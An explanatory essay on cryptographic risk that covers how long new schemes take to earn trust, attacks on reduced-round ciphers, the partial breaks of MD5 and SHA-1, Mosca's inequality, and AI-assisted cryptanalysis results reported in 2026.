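The theorem behind the attack was 14 years older than SIDH, but for 11 years nobody publicly applied it to SIDH. Finding a walk from its end curves alone is still hard, and Bernstein notes that the attacks do not seem to apply to an older isogeny scheme. In all three cases, the attacker broke the scheme without solving the famous hard problem, by exploiting something extra that the designers had needed to make the scheme work.

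Robert McEliece's encryption scheme, published in the same year as the knapsack schemes, has survived. To send Alice a message, Bob turns it into a longer string with an error-correcting code, then deliberately flips some of the bits. Alice knows a hidden structure in the code that lets her correct the errors. To everyone else the code looks random, and nobody knows a fast way to correct that many errors in a random code.

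Attacks on McEliece's system have improved too. In 2008 Bernstein, Tanja Lange and Christiane Peters broke it at the key size McEliece originally suggested. Larger keys restored its security, and the current version, Classic McEliece, was unbroken in the 2023 count. Its smallest public key is about 261,000 bytes, compared with 800 for ML-KEM, the lattice-based standard for agreeing on keys. NIST chose HQC over it in 2025, and Bernstein (2025), in *Classic McEliece*, complained that one of the cost figures in NIST's report was four times too high.

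### How long is long enough?

Here are the ages of these schemes, along with the hash function MD5.

| Scheme | Proposed | Publicly broken | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle-Hellman knapsack | 1978 | 1982 | 4 years |
| SIKE, counting from SIDH | 2011 | 2022 | 11 years |
| MD5 | 1992 | 2004 | 12 years |
| Rainbow | 2005 | 2022 | 17 years |
| McEliece | 1978 | no | 48 years so far |

A five-year wait would have caught only the knapsack scheme, and SIKE would have passed a ten-year wait. A 20-year wait would have caught all four, but it would also have ruled out every scheme less than 20 years old. These cases don't show what is typical, because they are famous partly for how long they took to break.

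The 69 post-quantum entries are a better guide. Cryptanalysts broke 21 of them in the 13-month first round, or about 28% a year, and 12 of the remaining 48 in the nearly five years after that, or about 6% a year. The first year of public attack removed many of the bad schemes, but 6% a year is still high for schemes that may have to protect secrets for decades.

Bernstein gives a formula for the risk that remains. Let p(M) be the probability that someone publicly breaks a scheme within M months of its proposal, and p(∞) the probability that someone ever does. If an organisation waits 36 months and then picks one of the unbroken schemes at random, the chance that it has picked a breakable one is

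(p(∞) − p(36)) / (1 − p(36)).

The risk is the share of schemes that will fail later divided by the share still standing. In his made-up example, cryptanalysts break 100 out of 1,000 schemes within 36 months and another 10 over the next 12 years. After the first 36 months, 900 schemes are left, so the chance of picking a bad one is at least 10 in 900, or just over 1%. He finds even that worrying, because cryptographers take much smaller risks seriously elsewhere.

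For the post-quantum entries, the same calculation gives 12 in 48, or 25%, with a wait of 13 months and only the breaks known by November 2023. The true figure may be higher, because nobody knows p(∞). A longer wait helps only if people find the remaining attacks during it, and neither the famous cases nor the count shows an age at which a scheme becomes safe.

### What waiting costs

Waiting for new schemes to earn trust is risky because a large enough quantum computer would break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the older public-key schemes that most of the internet has relied on. An attacker can also record encrypted messages now and read them once such a machine exists. NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions about Post-Quantum Cryptography* lists this threat as "harvest now, decrypt later".

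A hospital might have to keep its records secret for ten years and need five years to replace its encryption. If it waited for NIST's standards in 2024 before starting, it would send its last records under the old encryption in 2029, and those would have to stay secret until 2039. If someone built a quantum computer in 2035 that could break the old encryption, four years of records would be exposed while they still had to be secret. Each extra year the hospital waited would expose another year of records.

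Signatures are different, because recording them now doesn't help a forger. The forger needs a quantum computer while people still accept signatures from the old schemes. A long trial for new signature schemes is therefore less risky than one for new encryption schemes, as long as it ends early enough to leave time for the switch.

NIST has now set a schedule for that switch. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out how users should move to the new schemes. *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that NIST will deprecate, or discourage the use of, RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size after 2030.

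Hurrying has its own risks. The two main replacements, ML-KEM and the signature scheme ML-DSA, depend on lattices, so a big enough advance in attacking lattices could damage both. HQC doesn't depend on lattices and could replace ML-KEM, but it is not ready. Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026) pointed this out on December 4, two days after US agencies urged a faster move.

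A hybrid scheme can avoid the choice between an old risk and a new one by combining two schemes so that an attacker must break both. Cloudflare and Google paired SIKE with an elliptic-curve scheme in their experiment, so when SIKE was broken, the elliptic-curve part still protected any recorded connections. On the cr.yp.to blog, Bernstein compares the older scheme to a seatbelt and says that keeping it adds almost no overhead.

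Bernstein (2026) also argues that the rush to use new signature schemes on their own will do more harm than the quantum computers it is meant to guard against. He points to bugs in the new software, and estimates that attackers can break far more ML-DSA keys than quantum computers will have put at risk even years after the first quantum attack.

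## Are attacks on weakened versions of a cipher a warning?

Cryptanalysts can study a good cipher for decades without breaking it. Most of the attacks they publish are on versions with fewer rounds, and users have to decide whether an attack on, say, seven of ten rounds is a reason to worry.

### What a short version reveals

*Symmetric cryptanalysis*, a set of lecture slides by Bernstein (2026), shows the idea on TEA, a small cipher from 1994. TEA has 32 rounds and works on two 32-bit numbers, x and y. Each round adds a mixture of y and the key to x, then changes y in the same way using x. Part of the mixing shifts bits five places to the right.

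Suppose an attacker gets two messages encrypted that differ only in the leftmost bit of x, bit 31 (the rightmost is bit 0). When the cipher updates y, the difference spreads down to bit 26 of y. The next update of x spreads it to bit 21, and it keeps spreading down five places at a time. After four rounds it has reached bit 1 of x but not bit 0. If the cipher stopped there, the two ciphertexts would always agree in bit 0 of x, whereas with a random scrambler they would agree only half the time.

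A fifth round destroys this pattern. Subtler patterns last a little longer, but they also fade quickly as rounds are added. By attacking versions with fewer rounds, cryptanalysts can measure how quickly the patterns fade and try out techniques on a version where they are still practical to run.

Some attacks work no matter how many rounds a cipher has. Bernstein describes a variant of TEA with 1,000 identical rounds, whereas the real cipher adds a different constant in each round. The attacker collects the encryptions of 2^32 messages and looks for two messages, a and b, such that one round turns b into a. One round must then also turn b's ciphertext into a's. The attacker now has two examples of a single round's input and output. A single round is easy to analyse, so the attacker can work out the key from such examples. This is called a slide attack, and adding more identical rounds does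 not prevent it.

### The margins of AES, ChaCha and SHA-3

Aumasson argues that, unless a cipher has a flaw of that kind, adding rounds beyond some number R makes it no safer. Nobody knows R. If an attack breaks seven rounds, seven are too few, but eight may also be too few even if nobody has found an attack on them. Designers therefore add extra rounds as a security margin.

The margin depends on whether one counts every attack that beats the designers' claim in theory or only attacks someone could carry out. The table uses Aumasson's counts, updated with his later figure for AES and a ChaCha attack from *Enhanced Differential-Linear Cryptanalysis of ChaCha Based on Bit Puncturing* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026).

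| Primitive | Rounds | Attacked on paper | Margin on paper | Attacked in practice | Practical margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 10 | 7 | 3 (30%) | 6 | 4 (40%) |
| ChaCha20 | 20 | 7.5 | 12.5 (63%) | 5 | 15 (75%) |
| SHA-3 | 24 | 5 | 19 (79%) | 5 | 19 (79%) |

AES-128 is AES with a 128-bit key, and ChaCha20 is the standard 20-round ChaCha. The table leaves out the attack on all ten rounds of AES that takes 2^126 operations, and a distinguisher on 18 rounds of SHA-3 that takes 2^1024. The percentages are only a rough comparison, because a round of one primitive may scramble the data far more than a round of another.

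### DES and FEAL

DES has 16 rounds and a 56-bit key. For more than 15 years, nobody published an attack on the full cipher that was faster than trying every key, which takes about 2^55 trials because a symmetry halves the work. Researchers attacked shorter versions instead, as Biham and Shamir (1993) recount in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Full 16-round DES*. David Chaum and Jan-Hendrik Evertse attacked six rounds in 2^54 operations and showed that their method would not work on eight. Donald Davies attacked eight rounds with 2^40 known messages. Against all 16 rounds, his method needed more than 2^64 messages, but a cipher with 64-bit blocks has only 2^64 possible messages.

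In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, the technique the NSA already knew. Their attack on DES follows a particular difference between two messages, which has about a 1 in 234 chance of reappearing after two rounds. To cover 13 rounds it has to reappear six times, so the chance falls to about 2^-47. By analysing the remaining two rounds separately, Biham and Shamir could break 15 rounds faster than by trying every key. Attacking all 16 rounds would have required the difference to reappear a seventh time, which would have reduced the chance to 2^-55 and made the attack slower than trying every key.

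In 1992, Biham and Shamir extended their attack to all 16 rounds of DES by putting the extra round at the start. The attacker prepares messages in batches of 8,192, chosen so that 4,096 pairs in each batch have the right difference after the first round, whatever the key is. The extra round therefore no longer lowers the odds. The full attack takes 2^47 chosen messages and about 2^37 operations to analyse them.

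| Rounds of DES | Chosen messages needed |
|---|---|
| 8 | 2^14 |
| 10 | 2^24 |
| 12 | 2^31 |
| 14 | 2^39 |
| 16 | 2^47 |

From ten rounds on, every two extra rounds multiply the number of messages required by 2^7 or 2^8. This increase is gradual enough that the improved attack remained faster than trying every key through sixteen rounds.

Davies' method had also seemed to need more messages than exist, but *An Improvement of Davies' Attack on DES*, by Biham and Biryukov, extended it to the full 16-round cipher with a complexity of 2^50. Chaum and Evertse's attack did not get beyond six rounds.

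FEAL, which the Japanese telephone company NTT introduced in 1987 as a faster alternative to DES, did much worse. Bert den Boer broke the original four-round version within about a year, and the designers doubled the rounds to eight. In 1990 Henri Gilbert and Guy Chassé broke that version with about 10,000 chosen messages. The designers then let users pick the number of rounds, but each round scrambled so little that adding a few more didn't help much. Biham and Shamir found that differential cryptanalysis was faster than trying every key for any version with up to 31 rounds.

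### Skipjack's last round

The NSA designed the cipher Skipjack and kept it secret until June 1998. Before the end of the year, Biham, Alex Biryukov and Shamir had an attack on 31 of its 32 rounds. They had found a difference between two inputs that can never turn into a certain other difference after 24 rounds. If a guess at part of the key implies that this has happened, the attacker can rule out that guess.

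An attack one round short of the full cipher looked alarming, especially after what had happened to DES, but nobody has extended it. A 2002 paper claimed to break the full cipher, but in 2009 its author co-wrote a paper acknowledging that no attack on all 32 rounds was known.

The attack on 31 rounds of Skipjack took about 2^78 operations, compared with 2^80 for trying every key. It was only four times faster, so extending it to the last round would have been useful only if that added very little work. Biham and Shamir had found a way to add a round to their DES attack with almost no extra work, but nobody found one for Skipjack.

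### Too much crypto?

Aumasson thinks that margins are often too large because of how designers choose them. Designers who enter a public contest don't want their cipher to be broken, so they add plenty of rounds. That is sensible at the time, but nobody removes the extra rounds later, because the people who could argue for fewer have little to gain. The designers of SHA-3 even went from 18 rounds to 24 because of the 2^1024 distinguisher.

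In 2019 he proposed new numbers, for which he had "strong confidence" that no attack would ever come close to being practical:

| Primitive | Standard rounds | Proposed rounds | Speed-up | Rounds left above the best attack on paper today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 10 | 9 | 1.1 times | 2 |
| ChaCha | 20 | 8 | 2.5 times | 0.5 |
| SHA-3 | 24 | 10 | 2.4 times | 5 |

Part of his argument is that someone who wants a person's keys can buy a way into their phone or laptop for far less than it would cost to run 2^90 operations. By contrast, after new attacks on AES that involved several related keys, Schneier suggested in 2009 raising AES-128 from 10 rounds to 16.

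The extra rounds noticeably slow encryption on cheap devices. In *Speed, speed, speed*, Bernstein quotes Paul Crowley of Google, who worked on disk encryption for Android phones. Crowley found even 12-round ChaCha too slow, and complained that "it always looks better to call for more rounds". When Google wanted to add the 12-round version to Linux, Neves (2018), in *crypto*, a thread on the kernel's mailing list, judged its margin reasonable and somewhat better than that of AES, noting that attacks on ChaCha seemed to "hit a wall at 8 rounds". Donenfeld accepted in the same thread that 12 rounds were probably adequate.

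### The 2025 review

In *6 years after too much crypto*, Aumasson (2025) revisited his proposals that November and judged that all of them had held up. He found no meaningful progress in attacks on AES. The best practical attack still reached six rounds, and a 2025 paper had proved that differences spread close to ideally through eight rounds of the cipher. The best practical attack on SHA-3 still reached five rounds, and nobody had published an attack on eight-round ChaCha.

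However, attacks on shorter versions of ChaCha had improved a great deal. For six rounds, the number of operations needed had fallen from 2^127 to 2^57, which a small cluster of graphics cards could perform in minutes. But the attacker would also need control over the nonces, the numbers that make each message's encryption different, and 2^61 bytes of output. That is about two billion gigabytes, far more than anyone is likely to collect from one user.

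The work needed to attack seven rounds had fallen even further. The table adds results from the journal article *Improved Differential-Linear Attacks*, from Sharma, Dey and colleagues (2025), who recalculated how much work a 2024 attack requires, and from Wang and colleagues.

| Date | Operations to attack 7 rounds of ChaCha |
|---|---|
| 2008 | 2^248 |
| 2016 | 2^238 |
| 2022 | 2^231 |
| 2024 | 2^190, recalculated in March 2025 as 2^178 |
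| November 2025 | 2^148 |
| August 2026 | 2^142 |

Between 2008 and 2016, the attack improved by 10 bits. At that pace, the next 96 bits would have taken 77 years, but cryptanalysts gained them in ten, so anyone extrapolating from the early results would have badly underestimated the later progress. The attack is still hopeless in practice, and the version in Aumasson's review also needs 2^126 blocks of data.

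These figures are less certain than they look, because nobody can run attacks of this size. Tezcan, Leander and Hadipour (2025), in *Cryptanalysis*, used graphics cards to test some published results. The best known distinguishers for 7 and 7.5 rounds of ChaCha did not work. The best attacks on 10, 11 and 12 rounds of another cipher, Serpent, worked better than their inventors had estimated.

### Bernstein's objection

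Bernstein, who designed ChaCha, still recommends 20 rounds unless a device really needs the speed of 12 or 8. In March 2025, before the latest improvements, he used Aumasson's "strong confidence" in eight rounds as an example of overconfidence (Bernstein, 2025, *The McEliece cryptosystem*). He agreed that attacks might never seriously weaken the eight-round version, but said it lacked a comfortable margin. By his account, Aumasson had seen only small improvements in ten years of papers and assumed that ten years was long enough.

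Bernstein (2020) had already noticed that people drew opposite conclusions from the same evidence. The designers of SHA-3 cited one paper on ChaCha as a sign that the security of such ciphers is very hard to estimate, while Aumasson cited it to show that attacks don't really get better. Bernstein asked how cryptographers could protect themselves against confirmation bias.

The record so far gives both men some support. Eight rounds have survived, as Aumasson predicted, but the lull in progress on attacks that he relied on ended soon after he wrote. The best attack on 7.5 rounds now takes 2^242 operations, about what an attack on seven rounds took in 2016. If attacks on 7.5 rounds improve over the next decade as much as attacks on seven rounds have since 2016, the eight-round version will look much less safe, even if nobody has broken it.

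DES is a good argument for keeping a margin against techniques that nobody has published yet. In the late 1980s, the best public attacks reached eight rounds, and someone reasoning from those attacks alone could have cut the cipher to ten rounds. Differential cryptanalysis would then have broken it with 2^24 chosen messages, or about 130 megabytes of data. The 16-round version needs more than 10^15 bytes, according to *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, by Don Coppersmith of IBM. IBM's designers had known of the danger in the 1970s and built in safeguards against it, but outsiders who thought the cipher had too many rounds would not have known what the extra ones were for.

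*Too Much Crypto explained*, a later defence that Aumasson edited from an AI model's draft, compares security margins to those of bridges, which engineers design to carry more than the expected load, but not vastly more. The comparison is imperfect because engineers can estimate how heavy traffic will become, while cipher designers don't know how much attacks will improve. Aumasson himself says that removing one round from AES brings no meaningful benefit on modern hardware, so there is also little reason to take the risk there. The case for fewer rounds is stronger where speed decides whether people encrypt at all.

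### What an AI model found in July 2026

On July 28, 2026, Anthropic published new attacks by its model Claude Mythos Preview. The best known is on seven rounds of AES-128. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), it improves a method in which the attacker fills a huge table with intermediate results and then looks for matches. Earlier versions had to try all 256 values of an unknown byte at one stage and look up each one. Mythos devised a fingerprint that stays the same whatever the byte is, so one lookup can replace 256. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but with some other speedups the attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best.

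It still needs 2^105 chosen messages. At the speed of the Bitcoin miners described earlier, encrypting that many would take about 40,000 years.

Matthew Green, who writes the blog Cryptography Engineering (2026), called this a modest improvement on work from 2013. He put the attacker's own work at 2^89 operations and pointed out that the speed-up might not be real, since nobody can run the attack. Anthropic's researchers spent far longer checking the argument than the model had spent finding it. Green found the technique interesting but didn't think AI had weakened ciphers like AES in any practical way. He compared designing such a cipher to dragging a tractor into quicksand and burying it under cement, because the result is so messy that even much more intelligence may not be enough to untangle it. He allowed that AI might eventually find entirely new techniques.

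Two of the model's other attacks are practical to run but got less attention. One is on LEA, a 24-round cipher for small devices. The best earlier attack on 13 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of messages and 2^86 operations. Mythos found a 13-round attack that needs fewer than 2^30 messages and takes less than an hour on a desktop computer. Anthropic tested it by having it recover a randomly chosen key. In July, the company was still working out why some keys are harder to recover than others.

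The other practical attack recovers the key when Serpent is reduced from 32 rounds to six. Earlier published attacks on six rounds needed more than 2^70 pairs of messages and 2^90 decryptions. Mythos also improved attacks on several other primitives, including SHA-1, by less than tenfold. In *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis*, Schneier (2026) described Anthropic's findings as early results but "definitely something to watch".

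### Telling a warning from a curiosity

The number of unbroken rounds is a poor guide by itself. DES and Skipjack each had one left, and only DES fell. A more useful guide is how steeply the work of an attack rises with each round, and how far it can rise before trying every key is faster. The work rose gently for DES but rises extremely steeply for ChaCha, where an attack takes 2^57 operations on six rounds, 2^142 on seven and 2^242 on seven and a half. At that rate, attacking eight rounds would take more work than trying all 2^256 keys.

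A slope describes only present techniques, so it also matters whether the figures are changing and why. A small improvement to an old method usually leaves the next round as hard to break as before. A new method deserves more attention, particularly if it works on several unrelated designs, as differential cryptanalysis did. Biham and Shamir's book *Differential cryptanalysis of the data encryption standard* applies it to FEAL, LOKI, Lucifer and several other ciphers and hash functions. An attack that people can run is also stronger evidence than an estimate, even if it covers fewer rounds.

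By these standards, the new attack on AES is mostly a curiosity. It covers no more rounds than the 2013 attack, improves on it only by a constant factor and can't be run. The Serpent attack is a real advance against six rounds, but cryptanalysts already had theoretical attacks on 12, so the cipher's 20-round margin hasn't changed.

The LEA attack is closer to a warning. Breaking 13 rounds, more than half of the cipher, went from far out of reach to an hour's work in one step, and people have checked that the attack works. But the full cipher has 11 more rounds, and one result can't show how quickly the work grows with each round. The 14-round version, which Anthropic was studying in July, would be a better test. If breaking it takes only a few hundred times as much work as breaking 13 rounds, LEA's users should worry, but if it takes 2^80 times as much, they probably have a large safety margin.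 AI researchers who make a model misbehave in a small experiment can't make a similar measurement, because nothing in an AI model corresponds to the next round.

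## When does a partial break retire a scheme?

Replacing a primitive is expensive and breaks systems that depend on it. After a partial break, a scheme's users know that it is weaker than they thought, but it still works and nobody is reading their messages. The hash functions MD5 and SHA-1 were partially broken long enough ago that the full history is on record.

### MD5

Ronald Rivest published MD5 in 1992. Its fingerprints are 128 bits long, so anyone can find a collision in about 2^64 attempts by hashing random inputs until two fingerprints match.

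MD5 cuts a message into blocks and applies the same function to each block, feeding in the result from the one before. For the first block, the standard supplies a fixed starting value. In 1993 Bert den Boer and Antoon Bosselaers found two different starting values that led to the same output for the same block. Because MD5 allows only one starting value, this was not a collision in MD5 itself. In 1996 Hans Dobbertin found two different blocks that gave the same output from the same starting value, but he had chosen that value himself instead of using the standard's. He advised against using MD5 for signatures in new products, but MD5 remained in wide use.

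In August 2004, Xiaoyun Wang and three colleagues published collisions for the full MD5 hash function. By March 2005, Vlastimil Klima could find one in eight hours on a 1.6 GHz computer.

The most serious danger was to certificates. A website proves its identity with a certificate, a short document signed by a company that browsers trust, called a certificate authority. Early in 2005 researchers built two certificates with the same MD5 fingerprint and the same name but different public keys. Hoffman and Schneier thought this probably gave an attacker no advantage, since both certificates belonged to the same person. Forging one with a different name would take more than a simple collision. The attacker would also have to predict the serial number and dates the authority would put in the certificate, so Hoffman and Schneier suggested making these unpredictable.

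Three years later an attacker could do all of it. In 2007 Marc Stevens, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger had shown how to take two documents with different beginnings and add bytes to each until their fingerprints matched. In December 2008 they and four others used an improved version against RapidSSL, an authority that still signed with MD5 and numbered its certificates in sequence. Using about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles, they prepared a request for an ordinary website certificate whose fingerprint would match that of a second document, which named its holder as a certificate authority. RapidSSL signed the ordinary one, and they copied the signature to the other. They could now have issued certificates for any website, and all the common browsers would have accepted them. (They had given the forged certificate an expiry date in the past so that nobody could misuse it.)

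RapidSSL's owner stopped using MD5 the same day. According to Hoffman and Schneier's 2013 draft, many authorities had ignored the 2005 result, and even after the forgery they only "mostly (but not completely)" stopped using MD5.

In May 2012 researchers discovered Flame, a spyware program. Its makers had used an MD5 collision to forge a certificate that made Flame look like Microsoft software. The forgery was possible because one of Microsoft's licensing services still signed with MD5. Stevens examined the certificate and concluded that Flame's makers had used an unpublished collision method. Microsoft made Windows reject most MD5 certificates in February 2014.

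### SHA-1

SHA-1 dates from 1995. Its fingerprints are 160 bits long, so a random search for a collision takes about 2^80 attempts. In February 2005 Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu described an attack that takes 2^69, about 2,000 times fewer, and within months they reduced that to 2^63. This was a partial break, since nobody was known to be able to run the attack.

NIST told federal agencies in 2006 to stop using SHA-1 for new signatures by the end of 2010, then extended the deadline to the end of 2013. In November 2013, Microsoft announced that Windows would stop accepting SHA-1 website certificates in 2017. Certificate authorities stopped issuing them in January 2016, and Chrome stopped accepting them from publicly trusted authorities in January 2017.

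A month later, researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI published the first collision, a pair of PDF files with different contents and the same fingerprint. Finding it took about 2^63 operations, equivalent to 6,500 years on a single processor plus 110 years on a single graphics card. In January 2020 Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin extended the attack to documents with different beginnings, the kind of collision used against RapidSSL. They used it to forge an endorsement of an encryption key.

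The falling price had been fairly predictable. Hoffman and Schneier's 2013 draft estimated that a collision would cost $700 by 2021, but they had assumed that computers double in speed every two years and then mistakenly counted eight doublings in eight years. With four doublings, their method gives about $11,000, which matches Leurent and Peyrin's 2020 estimate. The close match is partly luck, since Leurent and Peyrin used a different attack and rented graphics cards instead of ordinary servers.

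In December 2022 NIST announced that federal agencies must stop using SHA-1 altogether by the end of 2030.

| | MD5 | SHA-1 |
|---|---|---|
| First published weakness | 1993 | February 2005 |
| First collision | August 2004 | February 2017 |
| First forgery using different beginnings | December 2008 | January 2020 |
| Rejected in web certificates | February 2014 (Windows) | January 2017 (Chrome) |
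| From weakness to collision | 11 years | 12 years |
| From collision to rejection | 9.5 years | one month *before* the collision |

Both warnings came more than a decade before the practical break. Users of MD5 wasted that time, and users of SHA-1 needed almost all of it to switch to another hash function. SHA-1 users may also have been lucky that no one attacked them sooner. Hoffman and Schneier wrote in 2013 that people widely assumed a SHA-1 collision was already possible in secret, and Flame shows that some attackers had unpublished methods against MD5.

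### How soon to switch

In 2005, Hoffman and Schneier disagreed about what to do during such a decade. Schneier wanted everyone to start moving to SHA-256, a newer hash function with longer fingerprints, "before there is a panic, instead of after". Hoffman doubted the harm and the choice of replacement. He also worried that systems that had switched would not work with those that had not, and that the move would confuse ordinary users. He said he would change his mind if someone found a practical attack before cryptographers had settled on a replacement.

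They also disagreed about new systems. Schneier thought these should use SHA-256 from the start, while Hoffman would have allowed SHA-1 wherever collisions did no harm. Hoffman had a reasonable point, since their memo lists seven common uses of hash functions and collisions threatened only two of them, signatures on messages and signatures on certificates.

Schneier has turned out to be mostly right. SHA-256 is still unbroken, so waiting for a better replacement gained nothing. By 2013 both men were telling everyone to move to the SHA-2 family, which includes SHA-256, and neither saw any reason to hurry to SHA-3.

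Even the judgement about harmless uses turned out to be wrong in one case. According to the memo, when two parties authenticate messages by hashing them together with a shared secret, the secret is "believed to prevent any sensible attack". RADIUS, a 1990s system that many networks use to check logins, does this with MD5 and puts the secret at the end of the message. If two messages collide before the secret is added, they still collide afterwards, so an attacker doesn't need to know the secret. In July 2024, twenty years after the first MD5 collision, a group that included Stevens used this to turn a server's "access denied" into "access granted" after a few minutes of computing.

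### Two attacks on AES that retired nothing

In 2009 Alex Biryukov and Dmitry Khovratovich published an attack on all 14 rounds of AES-256 that takes about 2^99.5 operations, compared with 2^256 for trying every key. The attack removed more than 150 bits of security, so it seemed far worse than the first attack on SHA-1, which removed 11.

But the attack needs messages encrypted under four different keys, and the attacker must choose how those keys differ. In each round, AES mixes the data with a separate round key derived from the main key. If two main keys differ in the right way, the differences between their round keys keep cancelling the differences between two messages. In AES-256, the round keys change slowly enough for this to continue through much of the cipher. Well-designed software picks every key at random, so an attacker never gets four keys related like this. The attack also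 takes 2^99.5 operations, which is out of reach.

Biryukov, Khovratovich and three colleagues soon developed a practical attack that broke nine rounds of AES-256 in 2^39 operations using two related keys. Schneier advised designers of new products to choose AES-128, because it derives its round keys more securely, but told existing AES-256 users that they had no reason to switch. The NSA continued to require AES-256 for American secrets.

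A weakness of this type can matter if someone uses a cipher for the wrong job. In TEA, the small cipher whose rounds Bernstein used as an example, every key has three others that encrypt identically. That hardly helps anyone read encrypted messages. But Microsoft protected the start-up code of the first Xbox by using TEA as a hash function, with the code in place of the key, so hackers were able to change the code without changing its hash.

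Andrey Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Christian Rechberger described the attack on all ten rounds of AES-128 that takes about 2^126 operations in 2011, and called it a biclique attack. It needs no related keys, so it applies to AES as people use it. It still tests every key, but it groups the keys and shares some of the computation within each group, so each test takes a little over a quarter of the usual work. Against AES-256 it takes 2^254.4 operations.

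An attack that still tries every key has little room to improve, because each key will always need some work. By 2015 other researchers had reduced the total work from 2^126.2 to 2^126.0. The attack on SHA-1, by contrast, became 64 times faster in its first six months. It also applied to signatures as people used them, and a rich attacker could already almost afford to run it. Neither attack on AES had all three of these features.

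### Mosca's inequality

The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a rule for deciding when to move to post-quantum cryptography. Let x be the number of years data must stay secret, y the number of years the migration will take, and z the number of years until someone can break the current scheme. If x + y > z, it is already too late to protect all the data.

To see why, suppose the migration starts today and someone sends a message t years from now under the old scheme. It has to stay secret until year t + x. An attacker who recorded it can read it in year z, which is too early if

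t + x > z, or t > z − x.

The last message under the old scheme goes out in year y, so if y > z − x, messages from a period of x + y − z years are exposed. For the hospital in the earlier example, x was 10, y was 5 and z was 11, which gives the four years of exposed records.

Now take a government agency at the end of 2026 whose files must stay secret for 25 years. EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) gives 2030 as the federal milestone for replacing the schemes that agree on encryption keys. If the agency finishes at the end of that year, y is 4. Suppose a quantum computer can break the old schemes at the end of 2036, so z is 10. Then

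x + y − z = 25 + 4 − 10 = 19 years.

Everything the agency has sent since the end of 2011 is exposed if someone recorded it. Fifteen of those 19 years have already passed, and no migration can protect the files sent in them. The agency still has reason to start, even if it is "too late", because the other four years are still to come and each year it cuts from its migration protects another year of files.

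An agency whose files need only five years of secrecy has a year to spare with y = 4. If it waited until 2035, the last year before NIST disallows the old schemes, y would be 9, and four years of its files would be exposed.

Nobody knows z. In 2015 Mosca estimated a one in seven chance that a quantum computer would break a common size of RSA key by 2026, and a one in two chance by 2031. No such machine exists yet, as Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’*. An organisation with serious secrets should plan for an early z that it thinks unlikely, because planning for the average guess would leave it exposed about half the time.

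The same inequality applies to partial breaks by ordinary computers. A partial break doesn't change how long data must stay secret (x) or how long migration takes (y), but it can lower the smallest plausible z. It should retire a scheme when that z falls below x + y, provided a replacement is likely to last longer.

For signatures, x is often close to zero, so the test is whether y > z, meaning that migration would take longer than the attack would take to arrive. Chrome took 12 years to drop SHA-1, so in 2005 anyone who thought a collision might arrive within 12 years had reason to start at once. Under Hoffman's rule of waiting for a practical attack, z is already zero when migration starts, and users are exposed until it finishes. The biclique attack barely changed z for AES, and the related-key attack barely changed it for anyone who picked keys at random.

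### The lattice attack of November 2026

Anthropic's quantum algorithm, published on November 30, is a much stranger partial break that targets structured lattices. Describing a general lattice in 512 dimensions takes a table of 512 by 512 numbers, which makes keys very large. Designers save space by building the table out of repetitive blocks. In the standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, each block has 256 rows, and every row is a shifted copy of the one above with a sign changed, so 256 numbers describe the whole block.

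Cryptographers had always wondered whether this repetition would help an attacker. The best practical attacks ignore it and treat the lattice like any other, as Keegan Ryan of the security firm Trail of Bits explains (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*). Anthropic's algorithm exploits it. If n is the size of a block and k measures how many blocks there are, the running time is roughly

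n^(c log n),

where c depends on k and grows with it. Mathematicians call this quasi-polynomial. As n increases, it grows far more slowly than the exponential cost of earlier attacks.

It also starts far higher. The table shows this with made-up constants. The old attack takes 2^140 operations at n = 256, and its exponent doubles whenever n doubles. The new attack has c = 32.

| Block size n | Old attack | New attack |
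|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^140 | 2^2048 |
| 1,024 | 2^560 | 2^3200 |
| 4,096 | 2^2240 | 2^4608 |
| 16,384 | 2^8960 | 2^6272 |

The new attack eventually becomes faster than the old one, but only at sizes where both are impractical. In ML-KEM and ML-DSA, n is always 256. Higher security levels use more blocks, which increases k and makes the new attack even slower.

The real figures are just as lopsided. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers formed that same week, tried to estimate how many quantum operations the attack would need against the smallest versions of both standards. Even under assumptions that favoured the attacker, it would need far more than 2^1000, a scale the group called "galactic". Anthropic found no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers. Its other three papers strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, which are slower to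 use.

CIRG also expects somebody to improve the attack soon, but it left open whether the improvements will ever matter at the sizes used in practice. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic, by contrast, had concluded that the method could not become a real-world threat. The company still counted the two standards among "the strongest public key algorithms available", but said it was now somewhat less confident in the mathematics behind them over the long run.

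The elliptic curve whose security fell to 59 bits is a reason for caution, since the new attacks of 2013 at first seemed not to affect it. The lattice attack would have to improve much more to be practical, but it also comes from a new idea. CIRG mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time. They build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how slow certain searches must be.

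### Why nobody withdrew the standards

CIRG advised everyone to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography. NIST (2026) responded on December 3 that it "remains confident" in its standards and told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" the move. Two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly backed the government's call to move faster. Johnson reports that the NSA has not announced any plan to move away from ML-KEM.

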